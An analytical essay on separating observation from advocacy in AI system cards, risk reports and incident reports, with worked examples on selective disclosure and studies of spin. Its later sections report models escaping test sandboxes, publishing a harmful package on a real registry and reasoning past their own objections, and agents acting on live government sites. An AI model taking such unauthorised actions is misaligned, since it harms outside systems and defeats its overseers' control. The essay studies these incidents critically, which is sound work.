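# Separating factual disclosure from advocacy in reports on AI capabilities and incidents

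## What AI developers and evaluators publish, and why

Companies that build advanced AI systems report how their new models scored on tests, which dangers they looked for, who tried to misuse the models, and what the models did without being asked. Outside testing organisations, government institutes, universities and campaign groups also publish reports. Lawmakers, customers, investors and journalists rely on these documents because few of them can test a model themselves and almost none can see what happens inside the company that made it.

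Many authors also want something from their readers, such as a new law, the defeat of one, or a sale. A *factual disclosure* is a statement of what somebody observed, measured or did, with enough detail for another person to check it. *Advocacy* is a statement meant to win support for a policy, a rule, a company or a course of action. Most organisations in this field do both, and doing so is not improper. But readers can have difficulty accepting the facts without also accepting the policy, and noticing when an author has chosen or worded the facts to support it.

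### The kinds of document

When developers release a model, they usually also publish a *system card* that sets out the tests they ran, the risks they looked for and the safeguards they added. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as common practice. The practice goes back to a 2019 proposal for "model cards" by the computer scientist Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, and the name "model card" is still in use. A system card is meant to cover the whole product and a model card only the model inside it, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that their contents overlap in practice.

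Engineers who build on a model, regulators, researchers and reporters all read its card. The developer uses the same test results to decide whether to release the model and what restrictions to apply. For example, Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) reports that the company judged that its model Claude Sonnet 5.5 could significantly help a person with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and released it with automated filters against such requests. Anthropic did not apply the broader limits on biology research that it applies to Claude Opus 5.5, because it rated Sonnet's ability to help develop new weapons well below that of Opus.

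Model cards vary widely in what they contain. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), a study by the US government agency NTIA, notes that Meta broke down the training data for LLaMA by source and percentage but described the data for LLaMA 2 only as a new mix from public sources. An outsider could not tell whether such a gap came from an executive's decision or from something about the system. Disclosure has remained uneven. In a sample of 100 model cards in *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), technical categories appeared more than 90% of the time and safety-critical ones often less than half the time. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compared eight release documents from four developers and pointed to a more basic limit, that the evidence most important to the release decision may never be shared outside the company.

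In a *risk report*, a developer argues that its models pose a stated level of risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025, assessed the risk that the company's models would act on aims nobody intended and so contribute to a later catastrophe, and called it "very low, but not fully negligible". Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, Anthropic now produces a new report every three to six months. Staff experts draft it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. Those two also decide whether development and release go ahead. The board also receives the report, at least 200 employees see it unredacted, and the public gets a redacted version.

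*Incident reports* are accounts of events in which an AI system caused harm, could have caused it, or acted outside its limits. Some also cover *near misses*, events that did not become incidents but could foreseeably have done so. AI developers, government bodies and private evaluators all publish these reports. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that on 30 July 2026 the company reported three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during testing. Five days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another Claude incident from its own tests. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how the testing firm Trajectory Labs and the research organisation Epoch AI each gave an account of the same episode, in which agents under test (AI models that act through software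 tools) had probed Epoch's live website for answers that did not exist.

The developer uses an incident report first to repair its controls. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, lists other users: evaluators who need real behaviour to test for, insurers who want to know which controls lower the risk, and courts that must tell a foreseeable failure from a new one.

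*Misuse reports*, or *threat reports*, describe how people use AI models for crime, propaganda or spying. Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team wrote *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm. Anthropic uses the findings to change its safeguards and, where it sees fit, passes intelligence to authorities and other firms. OpenAI has published similar reports since February 2024. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, Nimmo (2025) counted more than 40 networks that OpenAI had disrupted and reported by then, and named public awareness of abuse as one purpose of the reporting.

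These reports present selected cases. Anthropic wrote that the ones it shared "aren't typical misuse", as quoted by CyberScoop, so readers can't use them to estimate how common misuse is. The same report can also be summarized in very different ways. CyberScoop led with the claim that AI has erased state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* covered the largest section of the same report under the calmer subheading "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". Both summaries could be true, but they would give readers different ideas of the danger.

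A *benchmark result* is a score on a fixed set of tasks. Customers use these scores to compare models, and developers use them to judge whether a model has reached a danger threshold. The organisation that publishes a score is often not the one that made the test. The security company Gray Swan built one benchmark with the UK institute and its US counterpart to measure *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in the emails or web pages an agent reads. Anthropic reports that an attacker's chance of success within 15 attempts was 83.2% against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.1% against its successor, Haiku 5.5. A business that wants an agent to handle its mail could reasonably choose on that figure, but it would also need to know the test conditions, which are sometimes misreported. Six days after releasing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic corrected one passage that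 gave "a 1M token limit" (tokens are the fragments of text a model processes) to say that the budget was unlimited.

In an *external review*, an outside body assesses a developer's claims, with or without access to unpublished evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the 2025 pilot risk report. For the 2026 break-ins, Anthropic signed an agreement, initially for eight weeks, that gives METR transcripts and lets employees share confidential information with it. The company's board, its staff and the public read such reviews. Anthropic's policy is that they should carry significant weight, but the company still decides whether to proceed.

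### Four kinds of statement

Whatever the document, its sentences fall into four kinds: observation, interpretation, judgement of severity and recommendation. An invented incident shows the difference. A company tests an agent on booking meeting rooms and gives it a practice copy of the office calendar. The company's report contains these sentences:

- Observation: "In 3 of 400 runs, the agent read a password in a settings file, logged in to the real calendar and booked a room there."
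- Interpretation: "The agent knew that the real calendar was off limits and used it anyway to finish the task."
- Judgement of severity: "This was a serious loss of control."
- Recommendation: "Governments should license companies that build such agents."

Given the same logs from the three runs, another author could write that the agent mistook the real calendar for the practice copy, that the incident was trivial because staff cancelled the bookings within the hour, and that ordinary office security is enough.

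Each sentence needs different evidence. The logs show whether the observation is true. To test the interpretation, the company could run the task again with a clear warning on the real calendar and see whether the agent still uses it. Judging severity requires a scale and a decision about whether to count only what happened or also what might have happened. The recommendation depends on costs, alternatives and what people value, and three stray room bookings provide very little evidence about those.

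Published documents seldom separate the four neatly. Anthropic's policy lists "factual information" and "risk analyses" under separate headings in its plan for risk reports. It lists "advocacy efforts" as one item under another heading, on marginal risk. That heading applies when the company judges the industry-wide risk to be high and defends going ahead partly by comparing itself with other developers. But the factual heading includes a discussion of how well the safeguards work, which is largely interpretation, so readers have to sort the sentences themselves rather than rely on the headings.

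In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (AI behaviour that goes against what people intended) from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, but wrote that its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* concluded that the rating changed because of uncertainty rather than new evidence. That conclusion is open to dispute, since the incidents are themselves a kind of evidence. Readers who agree on every detail of the incidents could still rate the risk one level apart.

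Others can also add interpretation after publication. Axios reported from the same document that Anthropic had no plan to release an internal model called Model 2. *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental body, added a motive. Its summary, which is marked as AI-generated, attributed the decision to growing concern over misalignment and cybersecurity. The plan and the motive are separate claims, so a reader who wants to repeat the motive should look for it in Anthropic's own text.

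### What the authors stand to gain

Every interest that companies and campaigners have in how AI risks are reported can lead them to play those risks up or down.

| Interest | Pull towards alarm | Pull towards reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's sales | A dangerous ability is also evidence of a powerful product | Customers avoid products that act without permission |
| A share offering | Full warnings protect the company if investors later sue | Bad news lowers the price |
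| Liability | An early warning helps to show that the company took care | A frank account gives plaintiffs their evidence |
| Rules for the industry | Fear helps to win rules that weigh more on rivals | Calm helps to prevent rules that weigh on the author |
| An evaluator's access and income | Striking findings bring attention and demand for more tests | A harsh report may cost the evaluator its next contract |
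| A campaign group's cause | Danger supports a call for limits | Safety supports a call for open or faster development |
| A government's policy line | Danger justifies new powers and budgets | Calm suits a government that promotes the industry |

Some of these interests are on the public record. Anthropic filed papers for a planned share offering in October 2026. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) reported that OpenAI has a contract with the US Defense Department worth up to $200 million, and that the Pentagon had cancelled its contract with Anthropic over the company's concerns about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Policy positions can also appear alongside the facts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) introduces its case studies by recalling the company's submission to the White House on AI rules and its support for "democratic AI". OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat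 Report* (2026) included an AI-edited picture of a data centre that a probably fake account had posted on X. OpenAI needs data centres, so it has a commercial reason to want their critics to look inauthentic, though the account may well have been fake.

Of a company's interests, avoiding liability affects its candour most directly. Hoefer points out that a good incident report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is the same information a prosecutor would ask for. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied reporting in nine industries, including aviation and nuclear power. They found that few systems both teach safety lessons and hold companies to account, because people who expect a fine stop volunteering reports.

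Evaluators face pressure because they depend on developers for access. Anthropic's policy rules out external reviewers whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies, but an evaluator that gets half its income from developers would pass.

A company's interest in a statement is a reason to check it, but doesn't show that it is false. Nimmo wrote for OpenAI that criminals were using AI to speed up old methods and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. A company that sells AI would like people to believe this. The statement also matches the subheading that The Next Web gave to Anthropic's cases a year later. Testing either one requires looking at the cases.

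### One record for people who disagree

Someone who wants a licensing law and someone who thinks it would ruin a useful industry can still argue productively about what an AI agent did if both accept the same account of it. If the only account is mixed with advocacy for one side's policy, the other side has an excuse to ignore it.

In September 2026, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Scoop*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of "security incidents". The article's summary line treated the scale as a sign of control problems. Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026) gives a fuller account. The figure came from unnamed sources and combined successful attempts to get around safeguards with failed ones. Some incidents came from exercises in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and most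 were not known to have done harm. Mother Jones called them "rogue bot incidents" in its headline and argued that the public was relying on AI to regulate itself. A defender of the companies could cite the same figure as proof of thorough testing. The total alone is weak evidence for either view, and outsiders could not sort the cases because many were not public.

Most of what the public learned about serious incidents in 2026 came first from the companies involved. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Later that month it added that its agents had interacted with US government websites in ways it had not foreseen. Anthropic told the US government that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department site. *Improving Frontier AI Incident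 Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from the think tank GovAI, also credits disclosures to independent researchers, government evaluators and companies that agents had broken into, such as Hugging Face, the AI platform that OpenAI's agents attacked in July. But the evaluators and the breached companies were also involved in the events, so the public still relied mostly on insiders, though not only on the AI developers.

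CNA's *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, published in September 2026, found no broad US duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm. The public record therefore depends on what a company notices and when it decides to disclose it. For example, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the department in early October, and the police criticised the delay.

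## How true statements can leave a false picture

*Selective emphasis* means choosing, ordering or wording true statements so that they suggest more or less than the whole record supports. A company that reports an incident months late, or publishes only some of its test results, can mislead readers without printing a false sentence. So can a campaign group that collects the worst results from a dozen companies and ignores the rest. Writers often do this without meaning to, because they can't include everything and the facts that fit their own view tend to seem more important.

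Some authors leave a false picture on purpose. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) calls this *paltering*, the active use of truthful statements to create a false impression. The paper distinguishes it from lying, where the statement itself is false, and from staying silent while someone else makes a mistake. Lawyers have a related idea, the half-truth.

### Seven mechanisms

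The invented room-booking agent can illustrate all of them. In 3 of 400 test runs, it used a password from a settings file to get into the real calendar.

The simplest method is to omit results. Suppose the company also tested whether the agent opens colleagues' private appointments, and found that it never did. If the company published only that result, or a critic published only the result of the password test, either would be telling the truth. Medical researchers do something similar. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* covers 93 reports of heart trials whose main result was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily explain it. In 14% of the abstracts, the researchers drew attention to a significant secondary result.

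An author can also leave out the *denominator*, the total number of tests, runs or cases. "Testers caught the agent breaking into a live calendar three times" sounds worse if the report doesn't mention that there were 400 runs. A percentage can make the same problem sound too small. "The agent stayed within its limits in more than 99% of runs" sounds less serious than "about 7,500 unauthorised logins a year", which is what the same rate would produce across the million bookings customers will request annually.

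Comparisons depend on the *baseline*. "Our new agent makes unauthorised logins half as often as our old one" is not very reassuring if competing agents make none. A critic might write that the rate had "tripled in a year" because last year's agent did it once in 400 runs and this year's did it three times, a difference that could easily be luck. In 9% of the heart-trial abstracts, the researchers compared patients with their own earlier condition rather than with patients who had not received the treatment.

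*Order and headline* matter because many people stop reading early. A newspaper could run the headline "AI agent breaks into company calendar" and explain only in the ninth paragraph that a tester had left the password in the file by mistake. The company could title its own account "Agent passes 97 of 100 checks" and put the three failures in an appendix. In medicine, *spin* means reporting that makes a treatment look better than its results justify. Spin appeared in 11% of the heart trials' titles and 48% of their abstracts' conclusions.

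*Merged categories* hide the difference between serious and trivial cases. The total in "The agent caused 41 security incidents" might combine the 3 real logins with 38 failed attempts on the practice calendar. The score in "The agent scored 99% on safety" might include the same 3 logins among hundreds of checks for correct date formatting. The count of tens of thousands of "security incidents" that circulated in September 2026 also mixed serious cases with trivial ones.

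*Loaded verbs* add unsupported claims. "The agent escaped its test environment" could describe a request sent over a connection that the testers had left open. "The agent believed nobody was watching" could rest on one line of its output, "this calendar may not be monitored". Verbs can also play down an incident. If a company writes that the agent "wandered" into the real calendar, it leaves out that the agent used a password nobody had told it to use.

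The last mechanism is the *timing of release*. The company could disclose the three logins late on the Friday before a public holiday, a day after its largest customer renewed its contract without knowing about them. A campaign group that learned of them in March could hold them back until the week of a vote in June, leaving the people voting no time to check them.

A careful reader can catch a loaded verb or a slanted headline by comparing it with the rest of the document. Omitted results are harder to catch, because the document may contain no sign that the tests were run.

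### Ten tests, three results

A worked example shows how much omitted results can matter. Suppose a model is either dangerous or harmless, and a reader initially sees a 20% chance that it is dangerous (odds of 1 to 4). The developer runs ten independent tests, each with a 0.6 probability of an alarming result if the model is dangerous and 0.3 if it is harmless. The published report contains three alarming results and mentions no others.

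Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, is simplest to apply to odds. The reader works out how many times more likely the evidence is if the model is dangerous than if it is harmless, then multiplies the old odds of danger by that number.

Suppose first that the reader thinks the developer ran only three tests. A dangerous model is twice as likely as a safe one to produce an alarming result (0.6 against 0.3), so three alarming results multiply the odds of danger by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The odds rise from 1:4 to 2:1, and the reader concludes that there is a 67% chance the model is dangerous.

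Now suppose the reader knows that the developer ran ten tests and prints three alarming results whenever it has at least three. The reader then learns from the report only that three or more of the ten results were alarming. The chance of getting two or fewer is 0.012 for a dangerous model and 0.383 for a harmless one. Subtracting each from 1 gives the chance of three or more, which is 0.988 for a dangerous model and 0.617 for a harmless one. Three or more alarming results are therefore only about 1.6 times as probable from a dangerous model (0.988 ÷ 0.617). The odds that the model is dangerous become 1.6 to 4, a probability of about 29%.

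Finally, suppose the reader learns that the other seven tests were not alarming. The probability of such a result is 0.4 if the model is dangerous and 0.7 if it is harmless, so each one multiplies the odds by 4/7, and all seven multiply them by about 0.02. Combined with the eightfold increase from the three alarming results, this multiplies the original odds by 0.16, bringing them to about 1 to 25, or a probability of about 4%. Three alarming results in ten tests is the average for a harmless model, compared with six for a dangerous one.

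The same selection can also make a model look safer. Suppose another model gives seven alarming results and three reassuring ones, and its developer publishes only the three reassuring ones. A reader who thinks there were only three tests multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 4/7 three times and reaches a probability of 4%. A reader who knows that there were ten tests, and that the developer publishes only three reassuring results, learns only that at least three were reassuring. That has a probability of 0.833 for a dangerous model and 0.998 for a harmless one, so this reader stays near the starting point, at 17%. A reader with the full record multiplies the odds by 2 seven times and by 4/7 three times, a factor of about 24, and reaches 86%.

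| What the reader knows | Three alarming results printed | Three reassuring results printed |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks the developer ran three tests | 67% | 4% |
| Knows it ran ten and picked three | 29% | 17% |
| Knows all ten results | 4% | 86% |

A reader needs to know both the number of tests and how the author chose which results to report. If the developer had promised to report *every* alarming result, a reader who saw three and knew of ten tests could infer that the other seven were not alarming, and would reach 4% without seeing them.

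In the example, the tests are independent and all bear equally on whether the model is dangerous. Neither is true of most real tests. Ten versions of one prompt will tend to come out the same way, so ten results may provide little more evidence than one. If the three alarming results came from tests of whether a model can help make a biological weapon, and the seven clean ones from tests of rudeness, the seven would not be reassuring. One confirmed break-in also shows that an agent *can* break in, however many runs went well, but readers need the total number of runs to estimate how often it will.

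### When scepticism protects readers

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, readers can protect themselves from selective authors by assuming the worst about anything left out. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, for example, buyers assume that anything a salesman withholds about his product is bad.

Suppose ten developers have run the same safety test and scored from 1 (worst) to 10 (best), one at each score. Everyone knows that all ten ran it, and nobody can fake a score. If all ten kept quiet, readers would assume the average, 5.5, so the developers with 6 or more would do better to publish. Once they have published, silence means a score between 1 and 5, and readers assume 3. That gives the developers with 4 and 5 a reason to publish, then the one with 3, then the one with 2. Only the developer with 1 is left, and readers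 can infer its score even if it doesn't publish. Economists call this *unravelling*. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, wrote that most theories of the time reached the same conclusion, that full disclosure is the best policy for people who can make credible announcements.

Company managers withhold even information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, proposed that they do so because investors do not know whether the manager has the information.

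The example of the ten developers shows how this stops the unravelling. Suppose each had only a 50% chance of running the test, regardless of how safe its model was, and readers can't tell who ran it. Silence could now mean a bad score or no score. The developers who never ran the test would have averaged 5.5, so including them raises the average score readers should assume for a silent developer to about 4.6. A developer that scored 4 or less therefore does better by staying silent, and even readers who reason correctly can't distinguish it from one that never ran the test.

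AI reports are usually closer to this case than to the first. If a system card contains no result on how well a model can persuade people, outsiders rarely know whether the developer skipped the test or ran it and left out a result it disliked. They are even less likely to know how many versions of a published test the developer tried.

Some suspicion is still useful. In the example of the report with three alarming results, a reader might think it equally likely that the developer ran three tests or ten. If a developer with only three tests would print this report only when all three were alarming, the reader's estimate should be about 32%, close to the 29% of someone who knows there were ten, because a developer with ten tests is far more likely to have three alarming results to print. But the reader can make this adjustment only after considering that the developer may have run more tests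 than it reported.

Knowing how much evidence exists does not solve the problem if the author has room for only part of it. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) extends a model by Milgrom in which an author can show only a few of the pieces of evidence they hold. The author shows the most favourable ones, and readers expect this. As the pool of evidence grows, what readers can learn shrinks towards nothing. With fifty tests instead of ten, almost any model, dangerous or harmless, would give at least three alarming results, and a reader who knew this would leave their estimate at 20%.

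### Experiments on readers

Farina and colleagues tested their model on 414 undergraduates at Columbia and New York University, whom they divided into senders and receivers. In each round, a sender had a red or a yellow urn, with equal chance. Both urns contained balls lettered A to D, but 45% of the balls in the red urn were As, compared with 10% in the yellow one. The sender knew the colour, saw some balls from the urn, and could show the receiver either one or up to three of them, depending on the group. The sender had ten balls to choose from, fifty, or only as many as they could show, and the receiver knew which. The receiver then estimated the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more when the estimate was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate.

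When senders had no spare balls to choose from, they hid about a third of what they had. When they had ten or fifty, they hid almost nothing and showed their best balls. A rule forcing them to show three would have changed very little, because they already did.

Receivers became more suspicious when senders had more balls to choose from, but not suspicious enough. On seeing a single A, they put the chance of a red urn at 82% on average when it was the sender's only ball, and at 64% when the sender had picked it from fifty. A sender with a yellow urn and fifty balls has at least one A more than 99% of the time, so if every sender had shown the best ball available, the right answer would have been close to 50%. But in the groups that could show three balls from ten or fifty, between 9% and 17% of senders were what Farina and colleagues call deception-averse. These senders often showed poor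 balls when the urn was yellow, and earned less as a result. Even allowing for this, receivers lowered their estimates by only about two thirds to four fifths as much as the senders' behaviour warranted. The correlation between the real colour and the receivers' estimates fell from 0.59 when senders had three balls and could show all of them to 0.15 when they chose three from fifty.

Readers can also fail to notice what an omission means. In a laboratory experiment described in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders had either one or two attributes of the same thing that they could disclose. They revealed more bad news when there were two, because they expected receivers to distrust them if they disclosed one and withheld the other, but receivers did not become more distrustful.

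Rogers and colleagues studied paltering, which means giving true but misleading answers, in response to direct questions. In their main face-to-face experiment, 80 students each played a landowner negotiating with a buyer who secretly worked for the researchers. The land was worth much more for commercial building, which the buyer planned. When the seller asked about this, the buyer told the truth, lied, or paltered with a line such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

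| Buyer's answer | Sellers who understood the plan | Average lowest price the seller would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

The differences between paltering and lying could have been due to chance. Sellers trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally before they learned the truth. Afterwards, they rated the honest buyers 6.0 out of 7 for honesty, the palterers 3.0 and the liars 2.3.

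Other experiments in the same paper help explain why people who would not lie might still mislead. Of 550 people who imagined selling a faulty car, 71% chose to mislead the buyer when they could use true statements, compared with 55% when they had to lie, even though lying gave them a better chance of a bonus. In another experiment, people who had misled someone with true statements rated their own behaviour 3.4 out of 7 for ethics, while people who had been misled this way rated it 2.5. An author's sincere belief that a report is honest is therefore weak evidence that it does not mislead.

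The face-to-face experiment was small, and the buyers knew which answer they were giving. But an online version with 98 pairs of ordinary participants pointed the same way: 83% of sellers formed the wrong belief when the researchers had told the buyer to palter, against 38% when they had told the buyer to be honest. Other researchers have disputed the data in some other papers by one co-author, Francesca Gino. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page on who handled the data for this paper, three of her four co-authors say she helped collect data only for a survey of 184 executives, not for the negotiation experiments. The fourth did not know.

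*Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (Boutron, Altman and colleagues, 2014) describes a randomised trial with expert readers. The researchers took published abstracts of cancer trials that had a statistically non-significant main result and spin in the conclusion, and rewrote each abstract without the spin. They then randomly assigned 300 clinicians, all with experience of running trials, writing them up or reviewing research, to read either an original or a rewritten abstract, with 150 in each group. Those who read the spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). That is a modest effect, and the interval allows for a very small one. They rated the trial as *less* rigorous, so they apparently noticed some weakness and still thought better of the treatment. They were also more interested in reading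 the full article, which might have corrected them.

The effects were larger among patients and caregivers than among clinicians. In Boutron's *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, spin in news stories raised the average rating of a treatment's benefit from 5.8 to 7.5 for laboratory and animal research, from 5.8 to 7.6 for early human trials, and from 4.9 to 7.2 for later trials. Patients' lack of training may explain part of this difference, but they also read a different kind of text than clinicians did.

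Much of the exaggeration in health news starts before a journalist is involved. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examined 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the research papers behind them and 668 news stories. A claim counted as exaggerated if it went further than the research paper did.

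| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it after an exaggerated release | News stories that had it after a release without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claims that one thing causes another | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from animal or other non-human research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

This was an observational study, so it can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration. Press officers and journalists may each have been tempted to exaggerate the same findings. But reporters often work from press releases, which makes the causal explanation plausible. Sumner and colleagues also found no clear sign that exaggeration won more coverage or that caveats reduced it, so press officers may have been giving up accuracy without gaining coverage. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) found in *Causal overstatements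 reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* that causal overstatement in press releases later fell, which suggests that the habit can change, whether or not the 2014 study was the reason.

### From urns and drug trials to AI reports

None of these experiments used a report on AI. The urn experiment is the closest match, because a developer with a large set of test results chooses which ones to show, as the sender did with fifty balls. If anything, its results overstate how well real readers would do. The students knew how many balls the sender had and saw all of them after every round. The analysis covered only the last 15 of 30 rounds, when the students had had plenty of practice. People who read a system card seldom know how many tests there were and may never find out what the developer left out. A developer can also decide which tests to run, a choice the researchers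 deliberately did not give their senders.

The medical results support a weaker claim, that wording can sway even expert readers who can see the main result. The size of the effect would not carry over to AI reports, since it depends on the texts and the rating scale. Spin would also be harder to measure in AI reports, because many AI tests have no main outcome. A drug trial normally names its main outcome in advance, so an outsider can see when the write-up focuses on something else. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* notes that even in cancer research, estimates of how common spin is vary because researchers can't always tell a balanced account from a misleading one. Reporting standards that require authors to name their tests and outcomes beforehand would help with both problems.

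The negotiation experiments apply least to AI reports. In them, a seller of land faces one buyer and has nobody else to ask, whereas a system card has thousands of readers, including rivals, journalists and former employees, who can publish any omission they find. This should make paltering riskier for an AI developer than for the buyers, but only if outsiders can discover the missing facts.

Journalists may repeat a slanted account or correct it. CyberScoop and The Next Web drew opposite lessons from the same Anthropic threat report, showing more independence than the British health reporters did. But someone who read only one of those articles would still have seen only one outlet's selection from the report.

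Some authors writing about AI also make the danger look larger and others make it look smaller, whereas spin in a drug trial nearly always favours the drug. Readers of drug trials can partly correct for spin by discounting every claim a little, but readers of AI reports have to know which way the author leans before they can adjust for it.

Reading both sides does not recover the full record either. Suppose a developer publishes three reassuring results from ten tests, and a critic with the same data publishes three alarming ones. Each would do this whenever there were three such results to publish. A reader of both reports learns that between three and seven of the tests were alarming, and should raise their estimate from 20% to 25%. The full record could justify an estimate anywhere from 4% to 86%.

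## Telling observations from interpretations

Readers can sort a report's sentences into observations and interpretations, although they can't recover results the author left out. Sorting a whole system card would take a very long time, but most conclusions rest on a page or two, and sorting those pages is usually enough.

### How to label a sentence

Take one sentence at a time and ask which log, count or document would settle whether it is true.

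- If a record would settle it, the sentence is an observation, even if the public can't see the record.
- If two people could read the whole record and still disagree about a cause, a meaning or a motive, it is an interpretation.
- If they would first have to agree on a scale, it is a judgement of severity.
- If it concerns what somebody ought to do, it is a recommendation.

Many sentences combine an observation with an interpretation and need to be split. For example, "The agent logged in to the live calendar because it misunderstood its instructions" contains an observation (that it logged in) and an interpretation (that it misunderstood its instructions). Words such as "because", "realised" and "tried to" often show where to split the sentence.

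The label doesn't measure quality. An observation can be false and an interpretation can be very well supported. But a reader can't check an interpretation against a single record, so its author should print three things next to it: the evidence, how confident the author is, and the main rival explanation. The company with the room-booking agent could write:

"We are moderately confident that the agent mistook the live calendar for the practice copy. The two had the same name, and in all three runs the agent called the live one 'the test calendar' in its notes. The main alternative is that the agent could tell them apart and used whichever had a free room. We will run the task again with a warning on the live calendar to find out."

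Someone who prefers the alternative now knows what the company's view rests on and which result would count against it.

### Anthropic's post of 30 July 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is good practice material because Anthropic revised much of it six weeks later. The incidents happened in "capture-the-flag" tests, in which a model must break into a practice network and find hidden data. Anthropic told its models they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, the machines did have access, and three Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations.

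Much of the post consists of observations. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents across six runs. It began the review on 23 July, had identified all three by the next day, and sent notifications on 27 July. Its prompt set no limits on where a model could look for the data. Someone with the logs, emails and text of the prompt could confirm or refute all of this.

Anthropic's count of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access is an observation, but it is complete only if Anthropic knew which tests had a possible connection. Anthropic also didn't say how many of those runs actually had a connection, so dividing six by 141,006 doesn't give the rate at which connected models attacked real systems.

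Statements about what a model "believed" are interpretations, and Anthropic made at least six of them about its models. In one incident, the model Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic explained that the model "believed the package registry it was using to be part of the simulation".

Anthropic's evidence that Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation was the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. That text establishes only that the model *wrote* that it was in a simulation. Concluding that the model believed this requires assuming that its written reasoning reflects what drove its behaviour. The main rival explanation is that the model made the claim because doing so allowed it to carry on with the task. Anthropic also published some evidence for this explanation. Early in the run, Mythos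 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, and then argued its way back to the conclusion that nothing was real.

False belief was an even worse explanation for Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models. In all four of its runs, its reasoning eventually described the target as real, and it continued. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Later in the post, Anthropic gave this reasoning as the explanation for every run where a model had recognised a real system without stopping, but it gave no such evidence for the other two runs. A reader could have noticed this overgeneralisation in July from the post alone.

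Anthropic concluded overall that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around a model in a test, and Anthropic added that the line between the two kinds of failure isn't perfectly sharp. The evidence for an operational failure was strong, since no model could have reached a real company without the open connection. But a model that stopped as soon as it reached one would also have prevented the harm. When an event needs both causes, nobody can determine from the logs which one it is "closer" to. The choice affects how bad the news sounds, because an open connection is simple to close and was partly another company's mistake, whereas a model's readiness to carry on is a fault in Anthropic's own product. To its credit, Anthropic also wrote that it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

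### The closing comparison with OpenAI

The post ends with a list of differences between these incidents and one that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July. In that incident, OpenAI's models broke out of a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's systems.

Anthropic wrote that it had found its own incidents through a "proactive review", although it had explained earlier in the same post that it began the review in response to OpenAI's disclosure. "Proactive" is defensible if it means that no victim had complained, but many readers will take it to mean that nobody had prompted Anthropic to look. In the same list, Anthropic wrote that the affected organisations had not detected the activity. According to the body of the post, Anthropic had managed to reach only two of the three, so it had no basis for including the third.

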